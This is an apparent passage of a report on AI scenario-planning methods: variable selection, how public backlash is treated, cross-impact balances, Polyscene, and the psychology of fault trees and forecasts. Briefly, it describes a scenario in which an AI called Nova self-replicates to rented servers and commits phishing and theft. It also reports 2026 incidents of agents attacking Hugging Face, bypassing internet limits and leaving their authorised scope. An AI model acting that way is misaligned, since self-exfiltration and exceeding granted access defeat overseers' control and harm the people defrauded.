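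Each outlook combines a worldview, which is a belief about how the world works, with a management style, which is a way of acting on it. In the model, a worldview fixes many uncertain quantities at once, such as how strongly the climate responds to emissions, and a management style fixes the policies. Van Asselt and Rotmans could then combine any worldview with any management style, which gives nine futures. In three, people manage the world in a way that suits it, and in the other six they are wrong about how it works.

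Here is how the grid might look for AI:

| How AI really behaves | Leave it to the market | Let experts set limits | Restrict it in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes are easy to correct | **Match:** rapid benefits, quick repairs | Needless delays | Large benefits lost |
| Safe up to a limit | Companies cross the limit unawares | **Match:** steady progress below the limit | Safe uses banned with unsafe ones |
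| A small mistake can be permanent | Irreversible disaster | Experts set the limit too high | **Match:** slow progress, no disaster |

The grid represents much of what the dial leaves out. It separates what people believe from what is true, and in most of its futures the two differ. It also makes experts state their outlook, since a modeller who assumes that mistakes are easy to correct has to put that assumption in a row where others can see it. A ministry can use the grid to look for policies that do tolerably well in all three rows. Some of the six mismatches are worse than others, which is useful to know before choosing a column.

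Setting culture like a dial leaves out people's ability to change their minds. In the basic version of such a model, a government that trusts the market keeps trusting it through repeated disasters. Modellers can partly fix this. In 1998, Marco Janssen and Bert de Vries published a climate model in which simulated people gave up a worldview when events kept contradicting it, but they could switch only to one of the model's other two worldviews. Nobody in such a model can arrive at a new idea, such as the idea that a chatbot is a being to whom people have duties.

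Three outlooks may also be too few, and even a larger number leaves most of the variation unexplained. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, used provisional World Values Survey data on 40,960 people in 24 national samples. It sorted people into eleven profiles by their values and social position, leaving out their opinions of AI. The share who thought AI was good for humanity ranged from 49 to 62 per cent across the profiles, and most of the disagreement about AI was between people with the same profile.

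The study gives some support for coding culture as a set of variables. General optimism about science and technology was among the leading predictors of a favourable view of AI in every national sample, so a modeller could reasonably include it. How other values related to views of AI depended on which values people held alongside them. Secular reasoning went with a more favourable view of AI in one profile and possibly with a less favourable one in another, although the evidence for the second link was weaker. A model that gave secularism one fixed effect on attitudes to AI would be inaccurate for at least some of these people.

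The grid also assumes that beliefs don't alter the rows. This is reasonable for the climate, because the warming caused by a tonne of carbon dioxide doesn't depend on what anyone thinks about it. But a bank can fail because people expect it to. AI resembles both. Public opinion won't make a dangerous model controllable once it is running, but it may well influence how soon anyone builds one and how much time and money go into making it safe beforehand.

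## Whether public reaction and culture belong among the main variables

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, published in 2025, contains five scenarios with two endings each. In one of them, Diplomacy, frightened citizens call for stronger oversight and governments begin to cooperate on AI safety. In another, Arms race, people in several countries protest against secret state AI projects, with little effect. Public reaction appears in both, although the planners had decided not to make it one of their main variables.

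They published their reasons, so it is possible to test them.

### How 25 factors became nine

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, worked on the scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025. It began with 25 factors chosen for "decision relevance", meaning that they could change major decisions, such as where to invest billions or what an international agreement should contain.

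It then applied a second test, causal independence, and kept nine factors that seemed to influence one another as little as possible. It rejected upstream factors, which act on the main variables, and downstream factors, which mostly result from them. (The published lists account for 22 of the 25: nine core variables, ten upstream factors and three downstream ones.)

Each core variable is a yes-or-no question. Four concern the technology:

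- whether AI agents can reliably do ordinary office tasks
- whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster
- whether guardrails prevent large-scale misuse
- whether developers know how to give very capable systems the goals they intend

Three variables concern the developers: whether one of them is at least a year ahead of the rest, whether the United States leads China by less than a year, and whether anyone can download very large models. The last two are political: whether the American and Chinese governments have both launched huge projects to win an AI race, and whether at least 20 countries, including the United States, China and the EU, have made a binding agreement to restrict the most advanced AI.

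Public backlash counts as "yes" if more than 70 per cent of American, European and Chinese citizens want to shut down AI progress completely. The team classified it as upstream because it makes a safety agreement more likely, as well as an end to the training of ever larger models. Job loss means that AI has raised US unemployment by at least five percentage points. The team classified this as downstream because it depends largely on how autonomous AI systems are. Perceived consciousness, the most clearly cultural factor on the list, was also classified as upstream. It means that at least half of Americans regard AI systems as conscious.

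All three had passed the first test. The think tank thought public backlash was important enough to change major decisions but left it out because of where it falls in the chain of causes.

Nine yes-or-no variables give 512 combinations. The team removed many by looking at pairs and triplets of variables, and the four exclusions it explains would leave 210. One rules out an escalating US-China race unless AI can speed up AI research. Another removes futures in which powerful downloadable models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. The team considers such futures plausible but less useful to policymakers. It grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories and revised them with 20 experts.

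There are good reasons to be strict about which variables to include. Adding public backlash would double the number of combinations to 1,024, and adding job loss and perceived consciousness as well would raise it to 4,096. Public anger is also outside ministers' direct control, unlike the decision to negotiate a treaty.

### What happens when a common cause disappears

A team can drop an upstream factor without loss only if the remaining variables capture its whole effect. If backlash only made a treaty more likely, the team could write one future with a treaty and one without, and leave out backlash. But according to the think tank, backlash makes both the treaty and the slowdown more likely, which also makes them more likely to happen together.

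Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a backlash. With one, the chance of a treaty is 50 per cent and the chance of a slowdown is 60 per cent. Without one, they are 5 and 20 per cent. (All these numbers are invented.) The overall chances are:

- treaty: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 18.5 per cent
- slowdown: 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 32 per cent

A team that treats the treaty and the slowdown as independent multiplies these figures and gets a 5.9 per cent chance of both. If backlash is the only connection between them, the correct figure is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 9.7 per cent. The error matters more once one of the two has happened. A planner who sees governments sign a treaty should raise the chance of a slowdown from 32 to 52 per cent, but one who assumes independence would leave it at 32 per cent.

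The think tank chose not to assign probabilities, and its list of all combinations includes a treaty with a slowdown however likely that pairing is. But somebody still has to choose about ten stories from a couple of hundred combinations, and a pairing that looks like a coincidence is easier to discard.

The combination of a treaty and a slowdown also leaves out public reaction. With these numbers, 93 per cent of the futures with both also have a backlash. An AI company planning for a treaty and a slowdown might expect to keep selling its existing products. It would probably plan differently if it knew that most of its customers wanted the whole industry to stop.

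A team could preserve the correlation by linking treaty and slowdown directly, as in a cross-impact table. But without a variable for backlash, a labour ministry couldn't use the exercise to estimate the effects of policies that change the public's mood. If generous support for laid-off workers reduced the chance of a backlash from 30 to 10 per cent, the chance of a treaty would fall from 18.5 to 9.5 per cent, and the chance of a treaty with a slowdown from 9.7 to 3.9 per cent.

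The nine variables also omit whether developers have stopped training larger models. The closest variable is whether AI can speed up AI research, and the answer could be "no" because the public forced a halt or because the technology reached a limit. Planners would have to watch for different things in the two cases, as with the two versions of Precarious Precipice in the Ottawa workshop.

### An uneven filter

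The same reasoning would remove some of the variables the Centre for Future Generations kept. The Centre says that large-scale misuse could affect the chances of an arms race or a treaty, which puts guardrails upstream of two core variables. It also assumes that the US-China race won't escalate until AI can speed up AI research, so the race is partly downstream. No nine facts about AI could be fully independent, and the team claims only to have made its nine as independent as possible. Still, position in the causal chain doesn't fully explain why the team kept guardrails and left out backlash.

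The choice of experts may partly explain this. The think tank lists their specialisms as AI forecasting, Chinese AI governance, US national security and biotechnological risk. Experts in those fields could say a lot about guardrails and treaties, but they may have been less confident about public opinion.

The threshold for backlash may also make it look rarer than it is. The definition requires 70 per cent support for a complete shutdown, which is an extreme demand, in three very different places. In Diplomacy, a small group of "AI-refusers" grows into a movement of millions who hold tech-free gatherings, support businesses that promise human-only service, and influence policy debates in Europe. The variable could still have the value "no", because 70 per cent of the public hasn't asked for a shutdown. A lower threshold, such as majority support for strict limits, would probably be more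 useful.

The other two factors don't fit their labels perfectly either. In its analysis of the scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations warns that as AI displaces white-collar workers, public fascination could quickly turn to anxiety and lead to a backlash. In that case, more capable AI causes job losses, which cause a backlash, which makes a treaty more likely. The downstream factor and the upstream one are then part of the same causal chain between two core variables. The strength of that chain depends on such things as unemployment benefits, which differ widely between countries.

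According to the team, perceived consciousness is upstream because it mostly affects how likely a safety agreement is and what it contains. A yes-or-no variable can't represent the contents. If half of Americans thought AI systems could suffer, for example, a treaty might include rules on how developers treat those systems, but the scenario would record only that a treaty exists.

The same analysis describes the potential for societal resistance as "consistently underexamined", so it is a little odd that the team left resistance out of its main variables. However, the scenarios do describe resistance, sometimes in detail, so the omission did not lead the writers to overlook the public.

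But a narrative gives each future only one public reaction. By the think tank's measure of how far AI can do AI research, Arms race and Diplomacy follow the same course until 2027. In Diplomacy, an AI system called Nova then copies itself to rented servers and makes about $140,000, mostly from phishing and theft. The public is alarmed, and within weeks AI safety is at the top of the diplomatic agenda. In Arms race there is no such incident, the two governments are running secret military projects, and the protesters achieve little. A campaign group comparing the stories can't tell whether public pressure failed because of the secrecy, the rivalry or the lack of a dramatic accident, since all three differ between them.

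### Writing society separately

*Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, a preprint from Finland by Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024), proposes a way to make such comparisons. A team writes one set of scenarios about AI and another about the setting in which people will use it, which may be the whole world or a single organisation. The team then "injects" the AI scenarios into the different settings. Society therefore has its own set of scenarios, so the team doesn't have to choose between it and other factors when selecting a few main variables.

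Virmajoki and Laakkonen draw their main argument from the history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in the mid-1930s, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945, near the end of the Second World War. Virmajoki and Laakkonen ask what would have happened if the bomb had been ready in the early 1930s, when the world was in the Great Depression, extremist movements were growing, and Germany and Japan would soon be pursuing territory by force. Governments might have used the bomb in regional wars, or fear of it might have prevented the Second World War. They don't claim to know which, but they argue that the rest of the century would have looked drastically different, even with the same weapon.

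Arguably, someone who understood the physics of nuclear weapons perfectly could not have foreseen the Cold War without also thinking about the politics of the 1940s. Similarly, a team that knows what AI will be able to do in 2032 still needs to know what kind of society will be using it.

The argument applies to one of the ten upstream factors, a global economic crisis, which the Centre for Future Generations set aside, reasoning that it would mainly make it harder for AI developers to raise money. Virmajoki and Laakkonen ask what would happen if a major breakthrough came during a crisis. A clerk who loses her job to AI in a boom may soon find another, but in a recession she may not, which gives her more reason to support a party that wants to ban the technology. The nine variables can represent the shortage of money but not this effect on political support for a ban.

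The atomic example also shows a weakness in the proposal. The bomb's development depended on its setting, since the American government accelerated its research after scientists warned that Germany might be working on a bomb. Countries in the middle of the Depression might never have paid for such a project. If a team writes its technology scenarios and its society scenarios separately and then combines them all, some combinations will contain a technology that the society would not have built. Virmajoki and Laakkonen say the interactions should be plausible, but they don't give a procedure for checking. A team would need something like the pairwise test in morphological analysis.

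In their deliberately simple example, an AI tool groups research from different fields and suggests collaborations that people may not have noticed. In a university that keeps its departments apart, few researchers adopt it and little changes. In one that already encourages joint work, the tool speeds that work up and new fields may emerge. The example shows the advantage of crossing the two sets, because the technology is the same in both universities and any difference must come from the setting. But the example is hypothetical, and they haven't tested whether teams who use the approach make better plans.

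Treating public reaction and culture as main variables also takes more work, since combining the OECD's four paths with four societies would give 16 futures. Borrowing existing scenarios of society might save time, but many of these already include technology. The four in the British *Net zero society* exercise, for instance, differ partly in their technological progress. Combining them with the OECD's paths would specify the technology twice, sometimes with contradictory results.

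### Working back from governance to technology

An exercise by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, connected international politics with what happens in the workplace. Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence*, report how 21 experts considered Europe in 2045. The organisers had chosen four axes:

- whether countries coordinate the governance of AI or go their own ways
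- whether companies or governments direct AI research
- whether AI keeps improving exponentially or levels off
- whether AI mainly automates people's work or helps them do it

On the first day, one group developed four scenarios from the first two axes and another developed four from the last two. Each group reviewed the other's work, marking logical steps with blue dots and apparent mistakes with red ones. The participants then voted on which workplace future was most likely to follow from each global one.

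Most of the experts thought company-led research would lead to exponential progress and automation, because competition rewards speed and lower labour costs. They expected government-led research to be slower and to support workers, because governments want to avoid disruption. Their view on a political question, who leads research, therefore determined their views on two other axes, the pace of progress and the effect on workers. The OECD's scenarios work in the opposite order, starting with technology and leaving politics for later.

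The vote reflects what a small group of experts found plausible, and a minority disagreed, arguing that governments could also achieve exponential progress if they pooled their resources efficiently. Similarly, state-backed projects make AI advance very quickly in the Arms race scenario. The link between governments and slow progress might have looked weaker if that scenario's writers had voted in Brussels.

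Only the role of global governance remained to be decided. Aires Gomes and colleagues paired coordination with the harsher future and fragmentation with the gentler one, reversing the obvious pairing to avoid a simple utopia and a simple dystopia. In the first of their two final futures, countries coordinate while companies automate work rapidly. In the second, countries act separately while governments develop AI more slowly. These are two of 16 possible combinations, and the organisers chose between coordination and fragmentation based on what they thought would produce a useful discussion.

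The exercise partly supports the decision to treat job loss as downstream. Effects on work began as an axis, and the participants later derived them from another variable. But that variable was who directs research, not how autonomous AI is, and the participants thought other factors mattered too. Doctors and other workers with enough power might block automation, and labour would become more valuable if an ageing population shrank the workforce. Aires Gomes and colleagues conclude that bargaining power, job design and public purchasing help determine whether AI replaces workers. A team that derives job losses from AI capability alone assumes that all of these stay the same.

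None of the scenario axes represented public trust, and the public had a weak role in most of the four global scenarios. On the second day, the participants tried to design policies for the rapid-automation scenario. They considered taxing AI profits and paying everyone a basic income, then asked who could run such a scheme if people trusted governments less than companies. They came to see trust and legitimacy as a tighter constraint than technical feasibility. Trust became important only when the participants tested policies, long after the organisers had chosen the axes. It would make sense to test a few policies on draft scenarios while there is still time to add a variable.

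### What AI exercises vary and what they leave out

The table compares these two exercises with five others.

| Exercise | Varies | Derives or describes | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD paths to 2030 | Pace of AI progress | What AI can do, and what people still do | Differences in jobs, trust and policy |
| ARL and CNI | How far AI's designers foresee social needs; how far society adapts | AI capability, trust, regulation | A separate scale for capability |
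| UK scenarios of 2026 | Capability, access, security, adoption, labour displacement, global cooperation | Public sentiment, AI companionship | New UK policy; a public that stops AI |
| Ottawa workshop | AI progress, human control, number of leading developers | Policies to prepare for each future | Public attitudes and adoption, which readers can add |
| Intelligence Rising (eight players) | What governments and companies do, as players decide | Public reaction, as the facilitator decides | Roles for voters and unions |
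| Centre for Future Generations | Nine yes-or-no variables on technology, developers and geopolitics | Public concern, job loss, adoption | Detailed effects on particular sectors |
| Aires Gomes and colleagues | Global governance, who directs research, pace of AI, effect on work | Public trust, redistribution | 14 of the 16 combinations |

None of the seven exercises has a separate variable for public opinion about AI, though adaptation in ARL and CNI comes fairly close. But four of them vary aspects of governance (international cooperation, government action or both), perhaps because a treaty, unlike a change in public mood, has a text and a date.

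### The events of 2026

Planners might look to recent events to settle whether social factors deserve more weight. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got round limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed news that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

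These events show that a decision can interrupt AI development even when the technology hasn't reached a limit, which is a reason to include governance. They are much weaker evidence for including public backlash, because the company made the decisions itself and the reported reasons were incidents and test results. Fear of an angry public may have influenced its managers, but the reports don't establish that.

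The closest match among the 22 published factors is another upstream one, in which a leading company crosses a threshold in its own safety rules without the required protections in place. The Centre for Future Generations wasn't sure whether a company in that position would stop or find a way to continue. After 2026, a team might reasonably make the company's response a variable.

If a state such as Texas pauses approvals for data centres, public reaction may be more directly involved, because people who live near data centres can vote. Planners still need to know the reason for the pause. A pause that follows local protests is evidence of public influence on computing power, whereas one caused by a shortage of grid electricity belongs with chip shortages and other physical limits.

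Measured AI capability, however, kept rising at about its usual rate. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single index. The leading score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of 14 points a year since September 2024. These figures don't support the idea that public worry about AI had already slowed the technology.

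However, the index is weak evidence about the effect of the pauses. At 14 points a year, two weeks of progress adds only about half a point, too little to notice. The model that scored 167 also came out before the September pause, and unreleased models don't appear on the index. A shelved release matters to a hospital or a school even if capability inside the laboratory stays on trend, because nobody outside can use the new model.

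### When a social factor deserves a place

A social factor should probably be a main variable, wherever it is in the chain of causes, if changing it alone while holding the AI technology fixed would lead the organisation to choose a different plan. This test is a better guide than the factor's place in that chain alone.

Whether public reaction and culture belong among the main variables depends on who is planning. An AI company's security team would protect its models from spies in much the same way whether the public liked AI or hated it. A health ministry deciding whether to replace its appointment staff with AI would have to consider public attitudes, since hostile patients might refuse to use the system. Whether people believe AI is conscious would hardly affect either plan, but it could matter a great deal to a company that sells AI companions, because customers might demand legal protection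 for the companions.

A team can include a social factor without lengthening the list of variables. Two of the nine concern who is ahead in AI development, and they overlap so much that the Centre for Future Generations ruled out a "yes" to both unless there is a safety agreement. Replacing one of them with public backlash, set at a threshold below 70 per cent, would keep the number of combinations at 512.

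## Whether these methods widen the range of futures people consider

A set of variables may allow many futures, but managers read only four or five stories before they form a view of what might happen and make a decision. People who recommend systems maps, morphological analysis or cross-impact balances often say that these methods broaden thinking. This can mean that the finished scenarios are more varied than the ones the team would have written anyway, that participants come to believe more outcomes are possible, or that their organisation makes better decisions. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others, since a manager can read five very different stories and remain as certain as before about what will happen.

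### A gap in the climate scenarios

The best evidence that a method can make scenarios more varied comes from climate research. The Special Report on Emissions Scenarios, published in 2000 by the IPCC, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, set out four storylines about how the world might develop. Six modelling teams turned these into 40 scenarios, and the IPCC did not assign probabilities to them.

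Twelve years later, Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, re-examined the storylines with cross-impact balances, which score how far the parts of a future support one another. They ranked a very large number of combinations of these parts by consistency. The four storylines varied widely in consistency. The IPCC's set included a group of scenarios based on fossil fuels, but it gave less room to highly carbon-intensive development than the ranking would justify.

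A method for rejecting futures also found one that deserved more attention. It could do this because a computer goes through every combination, including those nobody thought of, while people who begin with four stories can check only those four. Schweizer and Kriegler argue that without a thorough check, writers may artificially restrict the range of futures they offer.

Kemp-Benedict (2012), in *Telling better stories*, concluded that the method should be useful for the next round of climate scenarios. Researchers preparing that round used it to rank about 1.5 million combinations of 13 social and economic factors, and worked with the 1,000 most consistent. Schweizer, in *Reflections on cross-impact balances*, discusses experience with using the method to look back at finished scenarios and to help design new ones.

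The gap in the older set depends on the experts' scores, and another panel might have found a different gap. The comparison also isn't an experiment, so to learn whether the method produces more varied scenarios, researchers would have to give two similar teams the same task and let only one team use the method.

### Counting different futures

Researchers who ran such an experiment would need to measure how varied the scenarios are. The number of scenarios is a poor measure, because five scenarios might differ only slightly in their growth rates. Researchers could instead measure distance, the number of variables on which two scenarios differ, or coverage, the share of possible pairs of states that appear together in at least one scenario. Measuring coverage would reveal the main gap in the UK government's 2026 scenarios, none of which combines very capable AI with little use of it.

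The two measures can give different results. In the invented cross-impact example with AI growth, public trust and great-power relations, the cautious world and the racing world differ on all three variables, so they are as far apart as two scenarios can be. Yet together they contain only six of the 12 possible pairs of states. For example, neither combines fast growth with high trust.

Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, measure variety by counting distinct endings. Their program, also called Polyscene, writes scenarios by searching through chains of events. An analyst lists the actors, their goals, and the possible events, with each event's conditions and effects. The analyst also chooses the variables whose final values distinguish one scenario from another, called drivers, and sets a budget, which in their case studies is the maximum number of events in a story. The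 program looks for every ending it can reach within the budget and returns one story for each. Stories that reach the same ending by different routes count as one.

In each story, actors must have a reason for each action, events must be connected, something the organisation cares about must have changed by the end, and the ending must differ from the one the organisation expects. The program applies its consistency rules at every step, so it excludes any ending that no permitted chain of events leads to, even if the parts of that ending are compatible. A pairwise check of end states can't exclude such endings.

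In their main case study, Abdelwahed and colleagues modelled wars between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, starting from news data up to the end of 2020. Six countries make 15 pairs, and each pair can be at war or not, so there are 32,768 possible endings. Limited to five events, the program reached eight of them. Five pairs were at war in at least one of those eight endings, and three of the five had fought real wars by January 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The other ten pairs were at peace in all eight endings, and none of them had gone to war by that date.

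Five pairs picked at random would have included all three wars only about 2 per cent of the time, but planners don't pick at random. The news data already rated three pairs as hostile at the start of 2021, all involving Iran, and listing only those would have included two of the three wars. The researchers also knew what had happened when they made the comparison, and they present it as an illustration, not a standalone test.

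The stories' endings are more convincing than the events that lead to them. In the story about Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine appeals to Iran for support against Russia shortly before the invasion. A foreign ministry that used this story to decide what to watch for would have looked for the wrong warning signs.

The number of endings also overstates the variety of the set, because four of the eight include war between Iran and the United States. The set omits some important combinations. All three wars were under way at once for three days in June 2025, but no ending has more than two. Allowing more events adds endings slowly. Six events give nine endings and seven give 11, but none of these contains all three wars.

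A second case study, on shipping routes, shows two reasons the program can miss a future. In January 2024, several European factories stopped production because attacks in the Red Sea had delayed their parts. The program included an event for stopping production, but the chain of events leading to it exceeded the program's limit, and even a limit of seven events would have been too low. At the Panama Canal, where drought had reduced traffic, the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across the country by rail. The program could not have produced that response under any limit, because its model contained no railway.

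### Why consistency checks undo some of the widening

People who map the links between factors may notice one that nobody had listed. Adding factors increases the number of possible scenarios, but a consistency check can then remove most of them, as it did in the UK exercise of 2023 and the astronomers' study of technology a thousand years from now.

Coverage and consistency can conflict. In the example with AI growth, trust and great-power relations, four scenarios are enough to include all 12 pairs of states, and there are two ways to choose them. Either way, three of the four are inconsistent under the original scores. A team that wants to show its managers every pair therefore has to include futures that its own experts consider unstable, because the consistent scenarios cover only half the pairs.

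Mapping can still add a future that the check would otherwise have rejected. In the future found earlier by mapping, AI becomes very capable although few people use it, because defence ministries pay for research. If the team scores only capability and adoption, this combination fails because low adoption deprives developers of money. If the team also scores military funding, its support for capability may outweigh the lost income, in which case the combination passes.

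Whether the map widened the final set of scenarios depends on what the team would have written without it, and published exercises rarely record this. Organisers could easily find out by asking each participant, before the workshop, to write down the three or four futures they think worth planning for, and then comparing these with the finished scenarios.

### People rarely notice a missing branch

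No experiment described here directly tests whether drawing a systems map changes what people expect. The nearest evidence comes from *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), which used a fault tree for a car that won't start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the figures.

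One group of 93 people saw a tree of reasons a car might fail to start, with six branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh labelled "all other problems". They estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. Two smaller groups of students saw trees from which the researchers had removed three branches. If these students had noticed what was missing, they would have moved the removed branches' whole share to "all other problems". The researchers repeated part of the study with car mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average.

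| Group | Missing branches | Share that "other" should have had | Share it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 47% | 14% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61% | 23% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44% | 22% |

People gave most of the missing share to the branches they could see. In the first student group, for example, the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 per cent. A second study repeated the result and also found, perhaps more importantly for planners, that people who saw the shortened tree thought a starting failure was less likely overall.

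Slovic and colleagues consider the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students to what the tree left out, but their figures suggest that expertise helped a little. The mechanics moved about 40 per cent of the missing share to "other", compared with 16 per cent for the students who saw the same shortened tree, although only 13 mechanics supplied the estimates for the full tree. In a later paper on experts and lay people, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were also less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

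This seems to happen partly because people don't think of causes that aren't listed. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested several explanations and found that this was a broad threat to estimates of likelihood. The problem was worse because it is often unclear which branch a cause belongs to. A scenario team may have the same trouble. If public backlash isn't on its list, someone who thinks of a boycott can file it under "adoption" and feel the list has covered it.

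If these results carry over to scenarios, a team whose diagram omits public opposition will probably underrate it, and may also underrate the chance that anything halts AI development. That is a fair argument for mapping, but estimating why cars fail is much easier than imagining the 2030s, and the participants didn't draw the trees themselves. People who spend a day building a map might be more aware of its gaps, or more attached to it.

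*Fault Trees* also reports that people gave a branch more importance when they saw it as two separate branches. The Centre for Future Generations uses four variables about AI technology and none about the public, so its list might make technology seem more important than the designers intended, regardless of what happens in the stories. In the study, extra detail in general had only small effects, so drawing more arrows between technical factors is a poor substitute for adding the missing social factor.

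### Whether people widen their own estimates

People who give a range for an unknown quantity usually make it too narrow. Slovic and colleagues report that when experimenters ask for bounds that should contain the true value 98 per cent of the time, the true value falls outside them in 20 to 50 per cent of cases. Specialists can make this mistake too. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that should have had a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer, but the actual height fell outside all seven ranges.

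Wider ranges would be an improvement for most people, and Paul Schoemaker's *Multiple scenario development* (1993) reported that scenarios can produce them. He asked business students for ranges before and after they worked with scenarios. The ranges tended to widen, but this depended on whether the students found the scenarios believable. A planner who makes the futures as extreme as possible may therefore widen readers' ranges less, because readers dismiss futures they don't believe.

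Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek found in 1996 that people who had read scenarios became more confident in their forecasts, yet those who had read conflicting scenarios also gave wider ranges. Both can happen because a person can feel that they understand a subject better while accepting that more outcomes are possible. Researchers therefore can't treat confidence and the width of ranges as measures of the same thing. An exercise may widen the range of outcomes officials consider while also making them surer of their judgement.

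The result that fits least well with the others comes from Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015), who studied field experts judging long-term investments. They found that using several scenarios caused no overall change in the experts' confidence, but did change their opinions of the investments. Experts tended to favour a project more after working with a scenario in which it looked useful, and they also moved towards flexible options.

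Some of the disagreement must be due to what the researchers measured. Widening the range for an oil price, as a student might, is different from saying how sure you are that a road is worth building, as a transport planner might. The participants also differed, and practitioners who have made such decisions for years may be less likely to change their judgments. Until somebody runs both tests on the same people, it seems reasonable to believe that scenarios can widen estimates of particular quantities, and to doubt that they make experienced people less sure of their decisions. These studies also don't compare ordinary scenario writing with mapping or cross-impact balances, so they can't show that the more elaborate methods widen estimates further.

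A wider range isn't always better. A forecast that between 0 and 100 per cent of hospitals will use AI is certain to be right, but it is useless. A good test would measure both how wide the ranges are and how often the outcome falls inside them. For scenarios that run to 2035 or 2040, researchers would have to wait a decade or ask about nearer dates.

### Whether organisations decide better

Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) came closer to testing decisions. They reported that scenario planning improved the quality of decisions and reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same facts appear as a gain or a loss. That is encouraging, but a laboratory task ends within hours or days, so it can show that people reasoned better about a case but not that their company was better off ten years later.

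Abdelwahed and colleagues write that the evidence on whether scenario planning counters biases such as tunnel vision is mixed, citing a 2023 review of reviews by Kathya Cordova-Pozo and Etiënne Rouwette in the journal *Futures*.

There is even less evidence about AI scenarios. The OECD, the UK Government Office for Science and the organisers of the Ottawa workshop have published scenarios, methods and in some cases recommendations, but apparently no comparison of decisions officials made with and without the scenarios. The health department's adaptation of the UK scenarios shows that officials used them, but not how they affected decisions. So there is currently no good evidence that AI scenarios have made a government's decisions better or worse.

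Some of the difficulty in evaluating these methods is hard to avoid. A government makes each decision about AI only once, and a good decision can turn out badly. Departments that commission scenarios may also already be better run, so comparing them with departments that don't could overstate the method's benefits.

A modest trial would still be possible. Suppose 20 teams of officials each assess the same proposal to buy an AI triage system for hospitals, and ten of them, chosen at random, work through scenarios first. Assessors who don't know which teams used scenarios could count the risks each team identified and note whether it asked for a way out of the contract. They would also have to record what the precautions cost. A one-year contract is more flexible than a five-year one, but if it costs 15 per cent more and nothing surprising happens, the hospital has wasted money. In the Phadnis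 study, experts moved towards flexible options, which is an improvement only where the flexibility is worth its price.

### Detailed stories can seem too likely

Some psychological evidence supports scenario planners who refuse to assign probabilities. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock described exercises in which specialists worked through detailed scenarios for the futures of countries such as Canada. Afterwards, they tended to give competing futures probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent. The more open-minded experts, who drew on many ideas instead of one big theory, were especially prone to this.

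Scenarios can make an event seem more likely just by making it easy to imagine. Suppose an official puts the chance of a binding international AI treaty by 2035 at 20 per cent. She then reads three stories about how it might happen. In one the treaty follows a serious accident, in another a summit between the United States and China, and in the third a wave of protests. She finds each believable and gives them chances of 15, 12 and 10 per cent. If only one of these can be the route to the treaty, her estimates now imply a chance of at least 37 per cent, although the stories gave her no new evidence.

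People gave more weight to a fault-tree branch when it was split in two, perhaps for a similar reason. Slovic and colleagues also warn that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, because it becomes easier to remember and picture. Their example is genetic engineering in the 1970s, when scientists publicly raised some remote and hypothetical dangers of their work and soon regretted it.

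The detail that makes a neglected future easier to take seriously can also make it seem too likely, which is a problem for anyone who wants scenarios to widen thinking. Tetlock's finding doesn't show that the official's first estimate was right, since 20 per cent may have been too low if she had never considered protests. But she needs to decide whether a story contained new information or was just vivid, and she can't tell which from how plausible it feels.

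Leaving the numbers out doesn't remove the problem. Someone who reads five scenarios without probabilities still has to decide how much to spend preparing for each, and may treat them as equally likely because they appear in the same report. Writing probabilities down at least makes it possible to notice contradictions, such as when an official gives 37 per cent an hour after giving 20 per cent for the same event.

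### What 350 experts expect by 2035

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked foreign policy experts who would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035 and how it would be governed. It published the results in July 2026 as *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*. More than 80 per cent expected governance to be fragmented, and only 5 per cent thought domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would keep up with AI. Three-quarters expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over the state.

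These figures are shares of respondents and should not be read as probabilities. Suppose 80 per cent of the experts each put the chance of fragmentation at 55 per cent, and the rest put it at 30 per cent. The average estimate is 50 per cent. If the majority instead put it at 95 per cent and the rest at 40 per cent, the average is 84 per cent. The survey's headline figure would be the same in both cases, but a foreign ministry should prepare for coordinated governance far more seriously in the first case.

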